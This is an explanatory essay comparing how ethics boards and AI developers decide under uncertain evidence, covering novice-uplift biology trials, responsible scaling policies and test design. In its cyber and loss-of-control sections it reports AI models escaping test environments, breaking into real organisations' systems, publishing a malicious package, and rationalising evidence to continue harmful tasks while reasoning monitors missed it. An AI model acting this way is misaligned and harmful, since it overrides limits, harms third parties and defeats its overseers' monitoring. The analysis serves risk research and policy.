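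Many boards have been more worried than this evidence warrants. Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo surveyed 123 trauma researchers for *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?* Of these, 60 per cent said a board had raised concerns about asking people about past trauma, and 14 per cent had had a study refused for that reason. Researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Six respondents described boards that wanted the most sensitive questions asked only in a clinical interview, the format that the meta-analysis associates with more distress. But evidence can ease a board's concerns. Of 16 researchers who had sent their boards data on participants' reactions, 13 said the concerns had since lessened.

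### Three levels of review and how caution defeats them

US rules try to match scrutiny to risk by sorting studies into three levels of review. Research in listed categories is exempt from board review. The chair or a few members can give other low-risk research an expedited review. Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board. HHS introduced the two lighter levels in 1981, largely to reduce the burden on social and behavioural research. The US surgeon general had already said in 1966 that much of this research involves no personal risk, as AAUP's *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* recalls.

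To qualify for expedited review, a study must pose no more than "minimal risk". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines this as harm or discomfort no more likely and no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations, but it doesn't specify whose daily life. Soldiers in training accept dangers that office workers would not, and children in violent neighbourhoods face dangers they never chose. Boards have to set the standard themselves, and they set different ones. When researchers sent the same study of online teaching modules to seven medical schools, one board required full review, four expedited it and two exempted it, according to *Medical students as human subjects in educational research*.

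Many boards have avoided the problem by choosing the heavier review. In a 1995 survey that the National Academies analysed, 35 per cent of boards never exempted anything, and 59 per cent of new studies went to a full meeting. About half of the chairs routinely sent interview-type research to the full board even though the rules allowed expedited review. The busiest tenth of boards used the lighter levels of review no more than the quietest tenth did, although they spent an average of only 3 minutes of meeting time on each new study, compared with 21 minutes at the quietest boards.

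A reviewer who sends a harmless survey to the full board as a precaution weakens protection overall, because the board then has less time for the drug trial next on the agenda. These figures are old. When the committee behind the 2003 report checked the websites of 47 major research universities, only 9 per cent offered no exemptions and 13 per cent no expedited review, though a university can offer lighter review without using it. Boards can also review studies too lightly. In 1995, 2 per cent of them never held a full review of a new study.

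The committee suggested classifying research by evidence instead of imagination. It thought a study should not lose its minimal-risk status just because someone might react badly, since that is true of almost any survey. It wanted either evidence that particular questions have caused significant harm or a direct link between the harm and the people taking part. For example, a police officer who answers questions about corruption could lose his job if his name got out. This standard still protects people when nobody has data, because a specific route to serious harm is enough, but reviewers have to describe that route, which Mustanski's board never did.

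### Biological misuse: trials with novices

AI developers have less evidence than ethics boards, though its quality varies by hazard. For biological misuse, the fear is that a chatbot could give a novice the skills to make a virus that harms the public. Researchers cannot ethically observe that whole sequence, but they can test whether AI helps beginners with harmless versions of the laboratory work.

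*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Anthropic (2026) says that ambiguous biological evidence helped persuade it to rewrite its policy, and mentions an extensive laboratory trial that it supported but does not name. That may be the Hong and Kleinman trial, since the funders of their trial include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded.

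The trial took place in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory. They received no protocols, and their only training was in safety and in using AI. Their main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus.

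Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, and with only nine successes the trial had little power to detect a difference. In an analysis devised afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

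AI helps novices much more with biology problems they can solve at a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on such problems. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This estimate is more precise than the laboratory one, but it covers a smaller part of what someone must do to cause harm. A person who can answer a question about growing cells may still contaminate them. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

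Together, the trials make a very large advantage for novices in the laboratory unlikely, at least with models from mid-2025, but they don't rule out a doubling. They also don't cover people with some training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Developers had already released stronger models by the time they published it in February 2026.

### Cyber harm: the break-ins of 2026

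Cyber harm can be studied through real events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for similar cases, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs.

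In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

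Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never combined an open connection with a task that the model could not finish inside the test. When Anthropic recreated that situation in September, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. For a gate, the rate among runs that gave the model an opportunity to cause harm is more useful, because customers will put a released model into situations that its testers never arranged.

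The models in these tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for the public. The company found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The break-ins are therefore strong evidence of what the models can and will do, but weaker evidence of how much harm a release would cause. They also show that a gate triggered only by release can come too late to prevent harm, because this harm came from the tests developers run to decide whether a release is safe.

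### Loss of control: experiments and warning signs

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct or stop it. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, so there is no rate to report. The evidence consists of experiments, smaller incidents and arguments about what more capable systems might do.

Anthropic's test incidents belong here too, although in July the company blamed them mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and regretted relying so much on the models' own account of what they believed. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence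 was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

Tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A monitor that reads models' written reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The faulty set-up cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized actions.

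Still, Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that a model had pursued a goal beyond its task, worked with other models or tried to evade oversight. The incidents show that a model can ignore evidence of harm and that monitors can fail to notice. The claim that this could lead to a system people cannot stop rests on argument. No harm rate will be available to replace that argument before the decision is due, so its quality matters.

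### What a clean record can show

A developer might reply that it has released many models and none has caused a catastrophe. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a record proves. Suppose each release independently has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance of *n* releases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

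(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

| Record without the event | Upper bound from the rule of three |
|---|---|
| 9 space shuttle flights by Challenger | 33% per flight (28% by the exact formula) |
| 50 AI releases | 6% per release |
| 394 phase 1 trials without a death from the drug | 0.8% per trial |
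| 11,028 places in those trials | 0.03% per place, or 1 in about 3,700 |

Even the phase 1 record does not rule out some deaths. More than 100,000 healthy people join such trials each year, so a risk of 1 in 3,700 would mean about 27 deaths a year. The per-trial bound is probably safer to use, because a dangerous drug threatens everyone in the same trial, so their outcomes are not independent.

Fifty AI releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk as high as about 6 per cent per release, which almost nobody would accept. The true risk may be far lower, but the record can't establish that. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 1,000, a developer would need 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, or one a week for nearly 58 years. The calculation also favours the developer, because it assumes that all releases are equally risky, although new models are more capable than most of those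 in the record. It treats the outcome of each release as settled, although people may still find harmful uses for models that are already available.

A clean record is even less useful for judging the gate. Suppose that, without a gate, each release carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Fifty releases would still go by without a catastrophe about 61 per cent of the time. With a gate that halved the risk, the figure would be 78 per cent, and with a perfect gate it would be 100 per cent. A clean record is more likely than not in all three cases, so it barely helps to tell a perfect gate from a useless one.

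### Counting the events that come before a disaster

Reviewers trying to prevent rare disasters have to learn from precursors, which are events that can lead to the harm and happen often enough for reviewers to count them. Shuttle engineers had found hot-gas damage to booster seals after flights that ended safely, and a leaking seal later destroyed Challenger. Precursors for an ethics board include unexpected serious reactions, breaches of confidentiality, and studies that enrol more people than the board approved. AI developers can count runs in which a model leaves its test environment, harmful requests that get past the safeguards, and dangerous actions that a monitor misses.

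The laboratory trial shows how much more we can learn from precursors. Nine completions were too few to compare, so Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers' model estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is a clearer warning than the main result, but it doesn't show that AI helped more people finish.

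A count of precursors includes only the incidents that a search finds. Anthropic's first search missed a set of test runs with internet access, and the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only while collecting records for an outside investigator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Misuse by customers is even harder to count. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, in areas including cyberattacks and biological misuse, but it omits those the company failed to detect. A rise in detected cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

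The designer also needs to define which events to count before they happen. In July, Anthropic interpreted the break-ins as mostly configuration errors, so a count of misaligned behaviour might have left them out. A definition based on what happened, such as "a model gained access to a system that its testers did not own", would have included them whatever the model believed.

A drop in the rate of harm also needs careful interpretation. In the recreated incident, Anthropic's newer models caused harm less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right about that, so it is hard to predict from these results how they would behave in a real system.

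Nobody knows what fraction of AI precursors would lead to a catastrophe, so counting them cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. The counts can still trigger a decision. On 23 July, the day its search turned up the first suspicious records, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests before it knew whether any outside system had been harmed.

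## Setting a threshold that evidence can settle

Stopping its cybersecurity tests was a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than holding back a finished model would be. For decisions about holding back models, developers have tried to set thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a further decision. It is usually the "if" part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, specified safeguards will already be in place.

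Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and has issued nine versions of it. Across those versions, the main question has been what to do when the available evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Safety levels and the promise to pause

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic modeled its safety levels on biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered harmless systems, such as one that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like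 thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

The company promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Under one numerical threshold, a model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50 per cent of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It intended the tests to give warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before the danger point. If that margin was real, a fourfold increase between tests would not take a model past the danger point undetected.

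Anthropic abandoned most of this after 13 months. Evidence could have settled whether a model passed half the tasks, but Anthropic no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards, so in version 2.0 it turned the 50 per cent threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could predict test results that precisely, and it admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the margin. It replaced fixed tests with a written argument that a model was far enough below the threshold.

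The company also changed how it would respond to rivals that developed AI dangerously. In 2023 it planned to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A footnote added that Anthropic's language models could not be excused for being dangerous because other companies' models were dangerous too. From version 2.0, a broader exception allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

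### Acting on doubt in May 2025

Under Version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a new model was far enough below each threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

That period began the same month. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards but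 could no longer rule it out, so it switched them on as a precaution.

The safeguards included AI classifiers that read requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, making something as large as a model harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

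The rule worked as a rule for ambiguity should, because Anthropic had decided in advance how to treat doubt and, when doubt arose, spent money on protection. But shortly beforehand it had also made the requirements easier to meet. At the end of March it dropped the promise to define the next level before reaching the current one. In May it excluded all sophisticated insiders, rather than only those working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that a widely shared technique for defeating the safeguards would put the model in far more hands than a theft by one employee. That is plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic had analyzed the threat better or had lowered the standard in time to meet it.

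### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic was calling its difficulty the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. It couldn't make a strong argument for high risk either, because passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory trials had been too slow and too ambiguous to settle the question.

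The rule for doubtful cases dealt with this inside the company, but Anthropic had also wanted to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade rivals and governments to act too. "We can't rule it out" is a good enough reason for a company to put a filter on its own product, but it is a weak argument for restricting everyone else's.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research had the same problem. It applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy did not require one. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

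### Who pays when a model crosses

People who interpret ambiguous evidence are tempted to choose the reading that burdens them least. An ethics board loses almost nothing by calling a study risky, since the researcher bears the delay, and many boards have sent harmless interview studies to a full meeting. An AI developer has to pay for safeguards itself, so it is tempted to judge the risk low.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, list Anthropic's incentives among the reasons for the rewrite. They say the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them.

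A simple model shows why the price matters. Suppose a company believes there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. If it has, releasing it without the required safeguards would cost the company *L* in harm, liability and reputation. The safeguards cost *C*. The company gains from treating the model as dangerous only if

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If the safeguards cost a hundredth of *L*, they are justified once *p* exceeds 1 per cent. If the required response is a long pause that costs half of *L*, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent, and the company itself estimates *p*.

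Anthropic describes the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable, but it expected the next levels to require protection against theft by governments. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw no plausible way to reach that kind of protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

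The May 2025 rule would then have required a very long pause because of evidence that Anthropic itself found inconclusive. The policy broke down because the evidence was ambiguous and the company was unwilling to accept the consequence. It had coped with ambiguity alone for nine months. This doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged any particular model, but nobody outside could have relied on its judgement when so much depended on the answer.

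### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and four smaller revisions followed by July.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdrawal of the model; a pause in training until security is adequate | Promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
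| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | One threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher, another at a dramatic acceleration of progress | One threshold, at replacing all of Anthropic's research staff or doubling the pace of progress |
| Biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
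| Main public document | Summaries of reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its promise to have stronger ones ready before building more dangerous models. The company argues that if it stopped building them while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone.

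Version 3.0 also removed references to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing without setting a threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and suggest that the company may have thought such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. About six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. This was one of the clearest cases of the company holding back a model, and its policy had no threshold for the danger involved.

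The remaining promises to delay are hard to trigger. One requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as Anthropic's. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Instead of a difficult question about its own model, it now has to answer an equally difficult one about other companies' secrets. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, which it doesn't specify.

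The threshold for AI research has also become harder to check. In version 2.2, it rested on Anthropic's estimate that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. As AI does more of the research, people can only guess how fast progress would be without it. In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was only offsetting a slowdown that had other causes. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

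### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic public assessment of the overall risk from its models. It grew out of the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), in which the company argued that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Risk Reports cover all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. They estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must approve any report whose argument relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous.

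This is a better document for judging risk than a list of completed tests, but it has no pass mark. Anthropic could report that the risk is high and release the model anyway, as long as it explained why. The old policy at least specified, on paper, what finding would stop a release.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how its rules for keeping data could help its safeguards. A company can do both without making anyone safer, although Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Another of the original goals is to get better at finding ways around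 its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them, and missing that goal would be much more informative about the risk.

### Whether the promise ever bound anyone

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and now works for Anthropic. Protecting models against jailbreaks needed work from teams with different managers and priorities, and he thinks the company's policy got them to do it. The security part of ASL-3 had mixed results, because people disagreed about what it required. The higher levels were far out of reach, and he thought this distorted planning and made honest risk assessment harder.

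He concludes that goals should be "ambitious but achievable" and that a company will describe its risks more candidly if doing so doesn't force it to stop. He concedes that a company with the flexibility to do the right thing can also use it to do nothing.

This is a good account of how to motivate a company, but it changes what the gate is for. If a developer bases its obligations on what it can achieve, meeting them doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Karnofsky answers that the industry recommendations still describe what low risk would take. The standard is therefore still stated, but Anthropic faces no consequences for falling short of it.

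Critics say that a promise isn't a commitment if the company making it can rewrite it. They argue that a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea when the time came. The company had encouraged people to expect more. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in support of a British government initiative, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

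As Anthropic's defenders can point out, every version of the policy allowed for revision and had some kind of escape clause. Changing the policy also took effort, since Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year. But in 2023 Anthropic had expected most updates to be incremental, and the emergency it described then was nothing like ordinary competition.

The critics are right about the promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew it before it was tested, so nobody will know whether the company would have kept it. Their criticism is weaker if it extends to the whole policy, because the ASL-3 rule changed what Anthropic built and released in 2025.

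Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive about it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it had to pause. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more, which they consider the best option. They doubt that the company would ever have paused anyway.

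They worry that disclosing unacceptable risk in a Risk Report will not cause the alarm that a pause would have. They also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and they worry that some may copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

As a fourth option, Anthropic could have kept a promise that applied in cases of doubt but made its consequences less drastic. Anthropic suggests in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding consequences.

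### How other developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to the same news report.

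In August 2026 OpenAI reached its own zone of ambiguity when, after a few days of testing Astra, a model in development, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which shows that a threshold can at least produce a prompt warning. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model became Critical. If a company waits until the model exists to decide this, it has to decide when delay is most expensive.

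Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first level for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, is closer to what matters than a test score, but it is harder to measure because testers would have to know how many people would try to build a weapon.

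Anthropic's wording used to be more exact. Version 2.2 compared what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year. Anthropic admitted that this comparison was hard to make in practice. The equivalent threshold in version 3.4 keeps the words "significantly help" but omits the comparison and the time limit.

The words "significantly", "severe" and "sufficiently" are vague in the same way as the "minimal risk" standard for ethics boards, which seven medical schools applied to one study in three different ways. When several boards disagree, researchers can see that the standard is vague. Only the developer applies its threshold to its model, so the vagueness can go unnoticed.

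### Rewriting one threshold

One threshold is "the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. A designer could replace it with something like the following, where the numbers are only examples.

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Testers randomly assign people with a science degree but no laboratory training to two groups, which attempt harmless versions of the hardest steps. One group uses the model without its safeguards, and the other uses the internet and the AI models of 2023. *R* is the first group's success rate divided by the second's. |
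| Uncertainty rule | The threshold is *R* = 2. A model is below it only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval is below 2, and above it only if the whole interval is above 2. |
| Default in the ambiguous zone | If the interval includes 2, or there has been no trial, the developer may release the model only with filters and monitoring at the ASL-3 standard. It may continue training. |
| Consequence above the threshold | The developer may not release the model until outside testers have spent an agreed number of hours trying to defeat the safeguards and failed. |
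| Expiry | A result lapses after six months, or sooner if a newer model does clearly better on agreed quick tests. The figure of 2 lapses after a year unless the decider publishes reasons for keeping it. Whenever either lapses, the default applies. |

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial produced a pooled estimate of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 2, the default would apply under the rule. The match is not exact, since the trial's comparison group could not use the AI models of 2023. Anthropic did roughly the same with Opus 4, but under the rule a reader could check the decision and would know what result would change it.

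The rule also makes thin evidence expensive for the developer. A small trial gives a wide interval, which leaves the safeguards in place, so a developer that wants to remove them has to pay for a larger one. Suppose the model gives no help at all, and a share *p* of each group succeeds. For an 80 per cent chance that the whole interval falls below 2, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1 − *p*)/*p* × (2.8/ln 2)²

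people. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95 per cent interval, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance. If 6 per cent of people succeed, as in the laboratory trial, *n* is about 510, more than six times the size of that trial's groups. If the testers choose steps that 20 per cent of novices can manage, about 130 are enough, which is a good reason to measure separate steps instead of the whole task.

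These figures assume a model that gives no help. If the model actually makes success 1.42 times as likely, the true effect is closer to the threshold, and even the trial with easier steps needs about 440 people in each group. A small trial can settle the question only when the model is far from the threshold, but developers most need an answer when it is close.

The expiry date makes this worse. Hong and colleagues took about six months to publish, so under a six-month limit their result would have expired at about the time it appeared. A longer limit would let a developer apply old results to much stronger models. Either way, the default will apply most of the time, so a designer should put more work into it than into the exact number. The default has to be strict enough to protect people while the answer is unknown, and easy enough to follow that the developer will keep applying it.

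### What better wording cannot fix

No trial can show that 2 is the right number. Tripling a novice's chances may add little risk if hardly anyone wants to build such a weapon, but raising them by half could be intolerable if many people do. Someone has to choose the number, and a precise rule can hide that choice. The harmless steps may also be a poor substitute for the real ones. Anthropic's 50 per cent test for self-copying was precise too, and the company dropped it because it no longer thought the result called for stronger safeguards.

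Some dangers can't be tested in a randomised trial. For example, Version 3.4 has a threshold for AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. A framework that accepts only measurable thresholds will leave out the dangers people understand least. OpenAI already sorts its list partly in this way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company puts areas that are poorly understood or lack adequate tests into a separate research category, which includes models that copy themselves, hide their abilities during tests or get round safety mechanisms. A designer may have to rely on a written argument and a strict default for these dangers.

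Rewording the threshold also leaves the developer free to change it later. A precise threshold makes a change easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A notice period would help, because employees, customers and governments could object before a weaker threshold applied to a model that was waiting for release.

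## Choosing tests whose result could change the decision

A precise threshold doesn't help much if the test gives nearly the same result for safe and dangerous models. Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a reviewer's mind, given what the reviewer believed beforehand and how often the test is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers think a new model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that their test flags 60 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. Of 2,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 safe. The test would pass 40 of the dangerous models and 1,520 of the safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 1,560 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.6 per cent, so a pass roughly halves the estimated risk.

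A weaker test might flag only 25 per cent of dangerous models. The 1,595 models that passed would then include 75 dangerous ones, or 4.7 per cent. The reviewers' estimate before the test was 5 per cent, so the test is almost a formality, although the developer can truthfully announce that the model passed.

In general,

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*)

where *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test flags and *f* is the share of safe models that it flags. The odds are the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe. The fraction is 0.5 for the stronger test and 0.94 for the weaker one. If *s* equals *f*, the fraction is 1 and the result means nothing.

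| Test | Risk before | Risk after a pass | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of dangerous models | 5% | 2.6% | 13.6% |
| Flags 25% of dangerous models | 5% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

A test can shift the probability that a model is dangerous without affecting the decision. Suppose the reviewers would hold back any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. With the stronger test, a flag stops the release. With the weaker one, the release goes ahead whatever the result, because even a flag raises the risk to only 6.2 per cent. But if the reviewers would accept no more than 1 per cent, the stronger test can't change the decision either, because a model that passes is still too risky. For a pass to lower the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, a test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch about 85 per cent of dangerous models.

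Nobody knows these rates for a real release test, because developers have few models they know to be dangerous. Reviewers can still ask whether a dangerous model would probably have got a different result. The board member who asked questions at the annual review only if a patient had died was using a test that most badly run studies would pass.

### Saturated tests and models that recognise a test

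A high score on a test for a dangerous capability is a warning. When nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, the test is saturated and flags safe and dangerous models alike. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Those tests therefore no longer helped to show that the model was below the threshold.

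METR had to replace many of its tasks for a similar reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. Building such sets is labour-intensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of skilled work.

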